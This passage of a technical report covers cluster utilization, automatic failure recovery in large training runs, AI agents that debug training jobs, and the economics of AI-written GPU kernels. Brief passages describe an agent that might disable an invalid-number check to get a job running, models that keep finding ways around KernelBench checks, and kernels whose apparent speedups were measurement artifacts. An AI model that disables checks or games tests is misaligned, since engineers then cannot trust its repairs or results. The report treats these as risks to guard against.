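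*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a method that removes most of these pauses. It divides a cluster into several learners, each with its own complete copy of the model and its own share of the data. A learner trains at its own speed and never waits for the others. A central program called the syncer keeps a shared version of the model on ordinary processors and combines the learners' progress:

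1. The model consists of 24 fragments, and the syncer updates one of them at each step, so every fragment gets an update every 24 steps.
2. The syncer collects that fragment from the learners that are ready. One is enough, but it waits briefly for more if this won't delay training.
3. It compares each learner's fragment with the last shared version and averages the changes, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text.
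4. It applies the average change to the shared version and sends the result back to the learners, which have continued training in the meantime.

If a chip fails, only its own learner stops. After a long absence, the learner copies its data from another one and rejoins. The researchers simulated fault patterns for very large clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average:

| Goodput | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
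|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| With elasticity | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The assumed fault rate is nearly six times that of Llama 3. At Llama 3's rate, a cluster would need about 870,000 chips to have as many faults as the simulated 150,000-chip cluster. The benefit would therefore be much smaller on the clusters that companies have described so far.

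The method also helps with stragglers. In a test that combined two generations of TPUs and added random speed differences, goodput was 84% when the syncer waited for all eight learners and 100% when it didn't. A run can add learners whenever other jobs leave chips idle. With twice the normal number of chips available for part of the run, a small model finished training in 75% of the usual time. Ordinary training gained nothing from the extra chips, because copying the model to them and exchanging data with them took too long.

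The drawback of this approach is that it changes how the model learns. Learners work with slightly different parameters, and one that returns after a failure may contribute outdated ones. Restarting ordinary training doesn't change the learning method, but with this approach researchers have to show that the model is still as good. When the syncer accepted one learner at a time without waiting briefly for others, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. The short wait restored it to 37.0.

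With the short wait in place, model quality dropped only slightly. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with eight learners and the simulated faults of 1.2 million chips averaged 69.8 on text tasks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training without faults. Mixture-of-experts models gave similar results. But the largest model in these tests had 9 billion parameters, and the real experiments used only thousands of chips. A company training a far larger model would have to weigh the extra goodput, perhaps a few percent at today's fault rates, against the risk of a worse model after months of work.

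## Diagnosing and repairing failed runs automatically

Before a failed job can restart safely, a person or program has to determine which machine to replace or which code change to undo. On large clusters, software that follows fixed rules now makes most of these decisions within minutes. Language models are starting to work on the failures that the rules can't resolve, which require reading code and logs.

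### From the alarm to the root cause

A full recovery has five steps:

1. Detect that the job has stopped, slowed down or begun to produce bad numbers.
2. Locate the machine, network link or piece of code responsible.
3. Isolate the machine, or roll the code back to an earlier version.
4. Restart the job from a checkpoint.
5. Find the root cause, so that the failure doesn't return.

The chips do no useful work until the restart is complete, but the search for the root cause can continue while the job runs.

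*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit failures, which leave a clear error message or exit code, from implicit ones, such as hangs, slowdowns and invalid numbers. ByteDance typically detected an explicit failure in about a minute and located its source in 2 to 15 minutes. Implicit failures took much longer. Engineers needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose one hang by hand, and more than eight hours of tests to find machines that were silently computing wrong results.

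The same symptom can have different causes. In one month, ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs had 62 crashes from illegal memory accesses. Hardware or other infrastructure caused 21 of them. The engineers' own code caused the other 41, so replacing a machine would have been the wrong response to about two thirds of the crashes.

### Isolating machines before finding the cause

Wan and colleagues built a system called ByteRobust that isolates suspect machines quickly and leaves the exact diagnosis for later. Thousands of idle GPUs cost far more than the temporary loss of a few healthy machines. ByteRobust starts with quick measures and tries slower ones only if the job still fails:

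- **Checks during training.** Monitoring programs check the GPUs every 10 seconds and the network every 30. If a GPU disappears, ByteRobust replaces its machine immediately. Network faults often clear up by themselves, so it waits for a second alert within five minutes.
- **Tests after a crash.** If the cause is unclear, ByteRobust tests the GPUs, the links inside each machine and the links between neighboring machines, and replaces any machine that fails.
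- **Restart.** If every test passes, it assumes that the fault was temporary and restarts the job on the same machines.
- **Rollback.** If the job fails again, it undoes the latest code changes. It does this immediately if the logs show an error in a specific piece of code.
- **Replay.** If the job still fails, it runs a smaller version of the job on separate groups of machines.

The replay can find one faulty machine among many in two rounds. Suppose a job uses 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. ByteRobust first divides them into six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 produces the error. It then forms six new groups by taking every sixth machine, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 produces the error. Only machine 13 was in both groups. The replay divides the model among chips the same way the real job does, because a standard stress test may not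 trigger the fault.

In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, replacing a machine after a check during training resolved 32.5% of failures. Restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7%, rollback 9.2% and replay 1.2%. None of these measures requires understanding the fault. Rollback, for example, works because a recent code change is a likely cause, even if nobody knows what is wrong with the change.

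A hung job writes nothing to its logs, so hangs need another method of diagnosis. ByteRobust collects stack traces, which list the functions a process is currently running, from every training process and groups identical ones. In an example with 16 machines, machines 0 to 11 had finished the backward pass and were exchanging gradients. Machine 15 was stuck in an earlier exchange, and machines 12 to 14 were waiting to send or receive data. Machines 12 to 15 belonged to the same pipeline, so ByteRobust removed all four without determining which was faulty.

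Automatic repair can remove eight machines from a 9,600-GPU job when only one or two are faulty. Engineers test the removed machines while training continues. After one hang, ByteRobust removed six machines, and several days of tests found defective GPU cores in two of them.

ByteRobust keeps spare machines ready with the training software already installed. It uses past failure rates to choose a number of spares that should be enough 99% of the time, which is four for a job on 1,024 machines. It can also change the training code without setting up the machines again. On 16,384 GPUs, this took 65 seconds, compared with 768 seconds for resubmitting the job. Changes that aren't urgent wait up to 24 hours for the next failure, so many need no extra interruption.

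### ByteRobust's results

ByteRobust identified 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures in three months, on a platform that ran 778,135 training jobs in that time. The totals from the paper's incident table are slightly higher, at 39,687 explicit and 6,096 implicit failures. The difference may be failures that ByteRobust missed, but Wan and colleagues don't explain it. Engineers also restarted jobs 9,582 times to change code or data.

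Wan and colleagues compared ByteRobust with a common alternative, in which operators choose stress tests according to the error message:

| Symptom | Average time with ByteRobust | Time for stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| Error in GPU code (CUDA error) | 93 s | 518 s, or no cause found |
| Network error (InfiniBand) | 60 s | 288 s |
| GPU memory error | 10 s | 600 s |
| Invalid numbers in training | 4,289 s | 7,200 s, or no cause found |
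| Code or data change | 57 s | No cause found |

The comparison is inexact because ByteRobust's times run from locating the fault to the restart, while the other column covers only the tests. But stress tests can't find a mistake in the training code, so rollback is a real advantage. Invalid numbers remained hard to resolve, taking 71 minutes on average.

ByteDance's three-month run with ByteRobust was productive 97% of the time, but Wan and colleagues don't report what the figure would have been without the system, so its contribution is uncertain.

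The diagnostic tools can also miss problems or cause them. NVIDIA's test suite for GPUs detected only 70% of the chips that were silently corrupting data. In another case, the test suite caused a slowdown by removing a setting that had kept the GPUs' clock speed fixed.

### Finding the faulty machine by majority vote

Locating the fault can take most of the recovery time when the job's symptoms look the same on every machine. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) cites an earlier study in which engineers took more than half an hour on average, and sometimes days, to find a faulty machine by hand. SCOUT speeds this up by comparing the identical copies of the model that most large runs already contain. If one copy behaves differently from the majority, it is probably faulty. The method needs at least three copies, and Llama 3's training layout had 128.

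To diagnose hangs, SCOUT has each training process record how far it has got and what kind of data exchange it is about to start. A separate program compares these records. It runs on the CPU, so it keeps working when the GPUs are stuck. If one process was about to start a different exchange from the others, the likely cause is a software error, and the job can restart on the same machines. If all the records agree, SCOUT recommends testing the hardware. Wang cites an analysis of PyTorch jobs in which almost all observed timeouts arose because processes had fallen out of step.

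To find stragglers, SCOUT makes the copies repeat one layer on the same input and compares their times. Otherwise a healthy chip might look slow because it had more text to process or was waiting for another chip. To find wrong numbers, it reduces each copy's result to a 64-bit signature and looks for one that differs. It also tracks which checkpoints predate any sign of corruption, so a restart doesn't load damaged parameters.

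SCOUT located all 344 numerical errors injected in one series of tests and raised no false alarms in 30 runs without faults. It also succeeded in all 120 of the main tests with hangs and delayed input. But the tests used at most 16 GPUs and simulated the faults in software. Wang didn't measure how much SCOUT slows a full training run or how quickly it finds real faults on a large cluster. ByteRobust's results are much stronger evidence because they come from production.

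### Restarting without a diagnosis

A simpler method is to restart a failed job after a fixed delay and hope that the fault was temporary. *From Detection to Recovery* reports how this worked on a cluster of 63 machines with eight GPUs each between August and December 2025. The cluster trained a 102-billion-parameter model on 60 machines at a time, with the other three as spares.

Three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of all exclusions from the large jobs. Many exclusions were precautions, and not all followed a confirmed hardware fault, so this share does not establish that a few bad machines caused most of the trouble. Operators kept a suspect machine out of training by giving it a small job of its own. Such jobs covered 69%, 97% and 100% of the time that the three machines were excluded.

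The researchers examined 751 monitoring measurements from before 10 GPU failures, but no single measurement gave a consistent warning, and many of the failures came on abruptly. Early warnings could have helped the operators choose which machines to exclude.

The automatic restarts formed 12 chains, each a series of attempts at the same job. Four chains (33.3%) got training running again, three of them after a single retry. Of the 104 sessions that operators started by hand, 13 (12.5%) reached training. These rates can't show that automatic restarts work better, because a chain averaged about six attempts and a manual session had only one. If each successful chain ended with its first success, 4 of 61 retries worked, or about 7%.

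| | Automatic | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries measured | 4 | 17 |
| Median downtime | 1.9 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Median wait before a restart | 11 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Range of downtimes or waits | Most waits 10 to 11 minutes | Waits up to 7 hours, downtimes up to 53 hours |

Operators usually restarted a job faster than the automatic system, but they could take hours at night or on weekends. The automatic system may therefore save time because it is always available, although four recoveries are too few to measure the saving. Two automatic episodes took 3.25 and 9.65 hours because replacement machines lacked valid software licenses.

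Restarting a job doesn't help when the fault is permanent. One job trained for 25.4 hours, crashed and then failed 30 times in a row. Such chains of failures used about 2.7% of total training time, and most involved software or network problems that a restart couldn't fix.

A few more rules would have prevented some of these attempts. NVIDIA's drivers report numbered error codes, some of which call for restarting the program and others for resetting the GPU or rebooting the machine. *From Detection to Recovery* proposes choosing the response based on the error code and waiting longer after each failed attempt. These rules still wouldn't help operators repair faulty software.

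### Agents that read code and logs

Diagnosing some failures requires connecting evidence from several places. On the 504-GPU cluster, a storage bottleneck appeared with 60 machines but not in tests with two to four. The five organizations running different parts of the system had to combine their monitoring data to find the cause. A fixed rule can detect slow storage but can't form a new explanation and design a test for it.

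Language models can do some of this work. Wan and colleagues describe an earlier system by Hu and colleagues that uses a language model alongside fixed rules to analyze logs. It has access only to the logs, which are of little use when a run hangs. A coding agent with access to the cluster can also inspect running programs, change settings and try to reproduce the failure.

Anthropic reports that a routine software upgrade on its own cluster began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the cluster, with few other instructions. Claude examined the running jobs and tested one environment setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two to three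 days.

The incident shows that an agent can go from a vague report to a tested repair. But it is one success that Anthropic chose to publish, and no engineer worked on the same problem independently for comparison. The company doesn't report how often similar attempts fail.

According to *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), OpenAI's researchers also used early versions of the model to monitor and debug its own training run, and engineers used it to find out why a cache was rarely used when the model served users. OpenAI describes a large acceleration but gives no figures for failures resolved, time saved or goodput.

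The available success rates cover more than repairing failed runs. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions at Anthropic on the most open-ended coding tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. These tasks included the crashed training jobs. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session succeeded, and the mix of tasks changed over time.

Anthropic also tested how well models choose the next step in an investigation, for example when a training run keeps crashing. It selected 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Each model was given only the work up to that point and proposed what to do next. A judge, again a copy of Claude, was shown how the session had turned out and rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's in 51% of cases and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%. The improvement between models is more informative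 than the comparison with researchers, which favors the models because every case started with a human mistake.

OpenAI's internal test of AI research skills includes debugging research systems and tasks such as optimizing kernels. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the combined index. Without separate scores for debugging, it is unclear how much of the gain came from debugging.

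### Bugs that raise no error

Some software bugs let training continue but make it learn the wrong thing. Suppose two copies of a model process different amounts of text. The first has 1,000 tokens and an average gradient of 2 for some parameter, while the second has 3,000 tokens and an average gradient of 6. The correct average over all the tokens is

(1,000 × 2 + 3,000 × 6) / 4,000 = 5

A program that simply averages 2 and 6 gets 4, which gives each token in the first copy three times as much weight as each token in the second. The loss may still fall steadily, so nobody notices the bug. SCOUT's majority vote can't detect it either, because every copy uses the same wrong average.

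Engineers can test a gradient by changing one parameter slightly and measuring the effect on the loss L:

gradient ≈ (L(w + h) − L(w − h)) / 2h

where w is the parameter and h is a small change. In the example, this would give about 5 and reveal that the program's value of 4 is wrong. The test needs two forward passes for every parameter, so it is practical only for small models or a few selected parameters. Rounding can also hide small errors, especially in formats with few bits.

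Another approach is to check invariants, which are conditions that must hold at every step of a correct run. For example, in ordinary data parallelism, all copies of the model must have identical parameters after each update. A bug that skips the gradient exchange, like one that Amazon's first-loss check missed, makes the copies differ after the first update. But the faulty average in the example would pass this invariant check, since all the copies remain identical. A useful tool therefore has to check many invariants.

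Wang describes three tools that look for such errors. TrainCheck works out invariants automatically and checks them during training. TrainVerify proves that the plan for dividing a model among chips is mathematically equivalent to the original model. OpGuard finds the first operation whose results don't match bit for bit.

After changing code during a training run, ByteDance engineers sometimes go back several steps, repeat them with the new code and require exactly the same loss curve. This check can reveal a change that accidentally alters training, but not a bug that was already in the old code. It may also reject a harmless optimization that adds numbers in a different order.

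Other silent bugs waste time without affecting what the model learns. On the 504-GPU cluster, part of a mixture-of-experts router used a mismatched number format. Fixing this made training 13.7% faster, according to *From Detection to Recovery*. Such bugs lower MFU, and a system that detects only crashes will miss them.

Agents could help by reviewing code and writing tests before a run starts. Anthropic estimates that automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot website, claude.ai. The estimate is retrospective and covers a different kind of software, so the rate for training code could be much higher or lower.

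An agent's repair could also introduce a silent bug. If the agent's only goal is to get a job running again, it might disable the check that stopped the job after detecting invalid numbers. The job would then restart and continue training with damaged parameters. An evaluator for repairs therefore has to test whether training is still correct as well as whether the job runs.

### How much goodput agents could add

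Agents can't add much goodput to a run that already has rules as good as ByteRobust's. At 97% goodput, a 90-day run loses about 65 hours, and eliminating that loss entirely would raise output by only 3.1%. An agent that diagnosed every failure instantly would achieve less, because the job would still have to restart and repeat lost work.

ByteRobust had already automated much of the slow diagnosis. In the three-month run, it resolved 27 implicit failures by removing machines or rolling back code. If each had taken engineers an hour and a half, like the hang they diagnosed by hand, the delays would have totaled about 40 hours, or nearly 2% of the run. An agent that replaced ByteRobust's rules could appear to save these hours without improving on the existing system.

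The gain could be larger in Anthropic's incident. If a failure stopped a whole cluster for two and a half days every 90 days, the cluster would lose 2.8% of its time. A two-hour repair would reduce this to 0.1%. But Anthropic's estimate of two to three days is for finding the cause, and the jobs may not have been down that long. A routine upgrade had triggered the crashes, so undoing it might have restored the jobs quickly, as ByteRobust's rollback rule does. In that case, Claude's discovery would have saved engineers' time and allowed the upgrade to go ahead, but added little goodput.

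Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account compares goodput with and without agents. A fair test would randomly assign the failures that the rules can't handle to agents or engineers, and measure the time until training resumed correctly.

The potential gain is larger on clusters with less mature software. Beam's goodput, for example, rose to 92.3% after Reflection's engineers improved fault detection. An agent might be able to make such improvements on clusters without a specialist team. It could also turn each new diagnosis into a rule that handles the same failure in seconds without another call to a language model.

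Agents may recover more capacity by finding out why jobs are slow than by repairing failed ones. During ByteDance's two production runs, engineers repeatedly installed faster training code, and MFU rose to 1.25 times its initial value in one run and 1.58 times in the other. Perfect recovery from failures could have added only 3.1%.

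## When an optimization repays its cost

Making a workload faster saves computing, but someone has to pay for the work, check the result and bear the risk of a mistake. Let K be what the workload would cost in computing without the change, and s the speedup of the whole workload. With the change it costs K/s, so the optimization pays if

K × (1 − 1/s) > W + C + E

W is the cost of the optimization work, and C is the cost of checking it. E is the probability of an undetected error times the harm it would do. K includes only the computing that the workload will use before someone replaces the code or the chips. The saving is real only if other jobs use the freed capacity.

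### The threshold without checks or errors

Suppose an engineer's week costs $10,000, an agent run costs $100, and either one would make a workload run 1.3 times as fast, cutting its cost by 23%. The engineer's week saves more than it costs only if the workload would otherwise cost more than about $43,000. For the agent run, the threshold is about $430. At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, $43,000 buys 75 days on a server with eight GPUs, and $430 buys 18 hours.

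| Speedup of the whole workload | Computing saved | Engineer's week pays above | Agent run pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01× | 1% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| 1.3× | 23% | $43,000 | $430 |
| 3× | 67% | $15,000 | $150 |

The threshold comes out far too low if s is the speedup of a single kernel instead of the whole model. *Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that made one operation in the language model Gemma 4 E2B 2.83 times as fast. That operation took only 5.9% of the measured operator time, so the speedup saved 3.8% of the total. At that rate, a $100 search would repay its cost only if running the model would otherwise cost more than about $2,600, compared with $155 if the whole model had become 2.83 times as fast.

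Some optimizations never recover the energy spent producing them. *Green Code or Costly Code?* (2026) compares the energy that language models use to optimize ordinary programs with the energy the new programs save. In 42 of 44 configurations, the new code used more energy on average than the human-written reference, so running it more often wasted more energy. The other two configurations needed about 3.4 million and 64 million executions per problem to break even. The tests didn't cover GPU kernels, and the models included small ones such as Qwen3.5-9B.

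### What an agent run costs

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) was an early attempt to measure what agents achieve on KernelBench for a given budget. According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, METR first removed 43 unsuitable tasks from the first three levels, including some whose correct output was close to zero or always the same constant. METR also dropped a level that relied on complicated outside code and added tasks from 2024 models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.

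METR reported an average speedup of 1.81. *Optimizing PyTorch Inference with LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nagaitsev, Grbcic and colleagues, 2025) puts METR's budget at $20 per task and 300 model calls per run. METR's published kernels are the best from several runs with models such as o1 and o3-mini-high. Nagaitsev and colleagues timed these kernels on their own H100s and measured average speedups of 1.40 on 30 Level 3 tasks and 1.50 on 14 of the added tasks. These figures don't contradict METR's, because they exclude the simpler levels. On the same two sets, torch.compile, which costs almost nothing to try, beat METR's kernels on the Level 3 tasks with a speedup of 1.64 but fell behind them on the added tasks with 1.29.

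The models METR used are long out of date. Nagaitsev and colleagues' system, PIKE, reached speedups of 2.88 and 2.57 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With o3-mini-high and the same number of calls per run, it reached only 1.58 on Level 3, so most of its lead over METR came from the newer model. Part of the gain also came from switching to 16-bit numbers, which an engineer can do without writing a kernel.

Agents have since beaten some expert code as well. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (Gai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports kernels for training mixture-of-experts models that ran 1.23 times as fast as hand-tuned ones. The price per kernel hasn't fallen in the same way, because newer models often cost more per token. *KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the same search costs $5.74 per kernel with o3-mini and $17.34 with GPT-5.4.

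Returns diminish as spending on optimization rises. PIKE's average speedup on Level 3 was 2.31 after $25 per task and 2.88 after about $51. The first $25 repays itself on any workload whose cost, K, is above about $44. The next $26 saves only another 9% of K, so it repays itself only when K is above about $300. Brodsky and colleagues also found that their longest searches cost much more without a matching benefit. They recommend spending more on operations that take a lot of time and have weak existing code.

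Optimizing a kernel requires GPU time as well as model calls. The full evaluation of *KernelOPT* (2026), another kernel agent, used about 1,100 GPU-hours and 115 million tokens. At $3 per hour, the GPU time would cost about $3,300. At Claude Opus 4.7 prices, the tokens would cost between $575 and $2,875, depending on how many were output tokens.

Searches over training configurations use even more GPU time. Amazon's agent used 669 GPU-hours on GLM-4.5 and found a 34% gain, which would save more than that on any run that would otherwise take more than about 21 hours on the same 128 chips. Its search on Mixtral-8x22B found no improvement, so it saved no GPU time. For a team that runs many searches, the average gain over all attempts, including failures, matters more than the gain from a successful one.

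### How checking and errors raise the threshold

Checking a kernel now often takes more effort than writing it. *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (Li, Khudia and Jin) describes Proteus, a system at Databricks that writes kernels for serving language models. Agents can draft many kernels in parallel, but Proteus has to test each one on a real GPU, in isolation and more than once. The engineers had expected the search to be the hard part, but they spent much of the early design work on the checker.

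Several of Proteus's early results were measurement errors. One kernel reused compiled code left over from an earlier attempt. Another replayed a batch of GPU launches as one unit, while the baseline made each launch separately. Proteus now clears leftover code, times both programs the same way and cross-checks with a second timer when necessary. It also keeps some input sizes hidden, flags speedups that the hardware could not deliver, and times the winning programs again before building on them.

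A Databricks post reports kernels 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best available in vLLM. The only search it describes in detail found a kernel 1.6 times as fast, on a single input shape. The post gives no dollar costs and no speedup for the whole model, so it can't show how much computing a kernel must save to recover the cost of developing it. All the validation it describes is automatic.

The last term in the condition, E, depends on what an error would destroy. Suppose an undetected error spoils the whole run, with probability p, and the team has to repeat the run with the old code. The expected damage is then p × K, and the condition becomes

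K × (1 − 1/s − p) > W + C

If p, the probability of an error, is larger than the share of computing saved, the optimization loses money however large the workload is. A speedup of 1.3 saves about 23% of the computing, so it loses money if p is above 23%. A change that saves 1% of a huge training run loses money even if p is only 1%.

The next table applies this to a speedup of 1.3, where a human review costs $1,000 (half a day of an engineer's time) and an automatic check costs an assumed $20.

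| Work | Checking | Chance of a spoiled run | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, $100 | None | 0% | $430 |
| Agent, $100 | Human, $1,000 | 0% | $4,800 |
| Agent, $100 | Human, $1,000 | 5% | $6,100 |
| Agent, $100 | Automatic, $20 | 5% | $660 |
| Agent, $100 | Automatic, $20 | 20% | $3,900 |
| Engineer, $10,000 | Human, $1,000 | 5% | $61,000 |

The agent's work costs a hundredth as much as the engineer's, but its threshold is only a tenth as high because the review and the risk are the same.

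Nobody has measured p for real training runs, but the usual tests let many faulty kernels through. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) examined 2,638 AI-written kernels that another system had already accepted, and found that 39.5% failed checks that don't depend on how much rounding error is allowed, such as whether a kernel gives the same output every time on the same input.

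Most of these kernels failed only because they returned an ordinary number when the input contained an infinity or an invalid number, where the original program would have passed the problem on. Without this test, the failure rate was 8.7%. Many runs never produce such inputs, so the kernels may work well in practice. But invalid numbers also alert engineers that training has gone wrong, and a kernel that hides them can let the damage go unnoticed. The kernels came from a collection of training examples for a kernel-writing model, so production kernels may have a different failure rate.

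### The cost of human approval

An engineer's hour doesn't get cheaper as models improve, and the amount of code to approve grows. If a reviewer could check 200 lines an hour, reading one of CompoundingKernel's 7,000-line programs would take 35 hours and cost almost $9,000. The break-even threshold at a speedup of 1.3 would be about $38,000, nearly as high as for a kernel that an engineer wrote and nobody reviewed.

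People still need to review kernels that pass automatic tests. Stanford Scaling Intelligence, which maintains KernelBench, recommends carefully inspecting any kernel with a high score, because models keep finding new ways around the checks. People also still steer some searches. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents wrote all the kernel code, but humans had to redirect them when they got stuck or generalized wrongly from a result.

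Human review takes less work if people approve the rules for checking kernels instead of each kernel. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) does this with mathematical proofs. Once for each programming language, experts describe the GPU and the meaning of each instruction in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. LARK then translates a new kernel into this description and checks that its threads can't interfere with each other. Agents divide the translated kernel into segments and write a proof that each one matches the corresponding part of the PyTorch program. Lean checks every step, so a mistake by an agent makes the proof fail instead of getting a faulty kernel approved.

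LARK verified nine of ten kernels from widely used serving software and found a real bug in the tenth, where threads could read and overwrite the same data at the same time. With Claude Opus 5.5, it also verified all five of the more complex kernels in an AI-written set. But the proofs don't rule out writes outside the program's reserved memory, and they assume exact arithmetic, so tests still have to catch rounding errors. If such a proof cost $200 and replaced the $1,000 review, the threshold would fall from $4,800 to $1,300.

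A simpler way to save review time is to let agents change only what can't affect the results, as in AlphaEvolve's search for tile sizes. Engineers then mainly have to check the speed.

### Workloads that nobody has tuned

Cheap automated engineering matters most for workloads that were too small to justify an engineer's time, because the large ones are usually well tuned already. SyFI (2026), a research group at the University of Washington, reports this pattern for VibeServe, a system that writes serving software automatically. VibeServe's software only matched vLLM and a similar program on a common, heavily optimized setup, but ran 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast on unusual ones. Similarly, Brodsky and colleagues' agent beat PyTorch on 13 of 24 operations where PyTorch runs its own code, but on only one of nine where it calls libraries tuned by the chip's vendor.

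*Auto-Optim* (Somov, 2026), published by the video company HeyGen, describes how Claude Code sped up the decoder of Wan 2.2, a video model. The decoder turns the model's internal results into video frames. On one H100, its time fell from 14.47 to 4.79 seconds, a speedup of 3.02 times. The agent took 18 experiments to reach this speedup, while HeyGen's engineers had previously taken 105 experiments that they steered by hand.

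The original program was easy to improve because it used 32-bit numbers. Switching to 16 bits alone cut the time to 8.42 seconds. Other standard measures, including torch.compile, cut it to 6.64 seconds, but the agent then got stuck on tiny adjustments. HeyGen's staff added a rule requiring the agent to make a structural change to the slowest part after two gains of less than 1%. A few experiments later, the agent reorganized the decoder so that the compiler could fuse much more of it, and the time fell to 4.82 seconds.

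The run was therefore not entirely unattended, although nobody told the agent what to change in the code. Its instructions also drew on lessons from HeyGen's earlier work, including a list of approaches that had failed. Some of the difference between 105 and 18 experiments probably comes from those lessons rather than from the agent.

Checking was automatic here as well. The agent couldn't edit the test, which compared the new video with the original, and a second agent repeated the measurements and searched the code for tricks. Somov measures the saving in experiments rather than dollars. If the whole process had cost $100 and GPU time $3 an hour, it would have paid for itself after about 12,000 decodes, or about 65,000 if the saving is measured against the 6.64 seconds that standard measures had already achieved. A busy video service would reach either number quickly.

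Research experiments are harder to optimize profitably because many run only once or change every week. An experiment that uses eight GPUs for two days costs about $1,150 at $3 per GPU-hour. A speedup of 1.3 saves $266, which would pay for a $100 agent run but not for half a day of human review. Even a speedup of 2.5, like the one NVIDIA's engineers got by removing a debugging option, would save only $690.

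Time can be as limiting as money. At a speedup of 1.3, the two-day experiment finishes 11 hours earlier, but the researcher gains only one hour if the experiment has to wait ten hours for the agent's search. Optimization is more worthwhile when many experiments share the same code. With 20 such experiments, the speedup saves $5,300, and one human review covers them all for $1,000.

A research team could also skip the review at first and repeat only its most promising experiments with trusted code. This would limit the damage from a kernel that makes a bad idea look good, but the team would probably never repeat an experiment in which the kernel made a good idea look bad.

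## How much room for higher utilization remains

No cluster can reach the theoretical output of its chips, so the realistic room for improvement is the gap between current values of allocation, goodput and MFU and the best values a working cluster could sustain. The gap is small for allocation and goodput. Meta's research clusters had about 84% of their GPUs occupied, Google keeps a stricter measure above 95%, and goodput on large runs ranges from 77% to 97%. MFU could in theory rise much more, but engineers disagree about how much of that gain is achievable.

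### What recent runs achieve

Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes the case that utilization could rise substantially. Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on kernels, argues that state-of-the-art training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach an MFU of only about 20%. Both are sparse models trained with 8-bit arithmetic.

The developers' figures are about twice as high because they imply a different peak. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) puts the MFU at 43.7% of the 16-bit peak, or 38.9% if only the necessary half of the attention arithmetic counts. As a cross-check, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 1,543 tokens per second per GPU. At 6 FLOP per token for each of the model's 37 billion active parameters, that is 343 trillion FLOP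 per second, or 35% of the 16-bit peak before adding attention.

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports 390 trillion FLOP per second per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters. If the GPUs were H100s, this is 39% of their 16-bit peak and 20% of their 8-bit peak.

The table adds two sources. NVIDIA's engineers published tuned speeds for sparse models in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), and *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model for mathematics and web search.

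| Run | Chips | Format | Model | MFU, 16-bit peak | MFU, peak of the format used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | Up to 16,384 H100 | 16-bit | Dense | 38–43% | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800 | 8-bit | Sparse | 39–44% | 19–22% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | 32,000, probably H100 | 8-bit | Sparse | 39% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA test (2026) | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | Sparse | 37% | 19% |
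| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA test (2026) | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | Sparse | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA test (2026) | 256 GB300 | 8-bit | Sparse | 55% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B, NVIDIA test (2026) | 256 H100 | 16-bit | Sparse | 32% | 32% |
| ZGCM-1 (2026) | H100 | 8-bit | Compared with a 7B dense model | 59% | 30% |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300 | 16-bit | Sparse | 21% | 21% |

For the GB200 and GB300, the table uses a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second, the same figure Reflection uses for Beam. With a peak of 2,500 trillion, the 38% would fall to 34% and the 55% to 49%.

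Fu's 20% is therefore correct for sparse models that train in 8 bits, measured against the 8-bit peak. The same runs reach about 40% of the 16-bit peak, so the 20% doesn't mean that their engineers use the chips half as well as Meta did for Llama 3. Beam is a clearer case of low utilization because it reached only 21% in 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's 38% for a 16-bit sparse model comes from a benchmark that spread tokens evenly over the experts, so a production run would probably reach a lower utilization.

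Utilization also varies between stages of training the same model. When Reflection continued training Beam on longer texts, median MFU fell to 13.7% at 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000. These values understate how busy the chips were, because Reflection leaves the attention arithmetic, which grows with the length of the text, out of its MFU calculation.

### What keeps MFU below 100%

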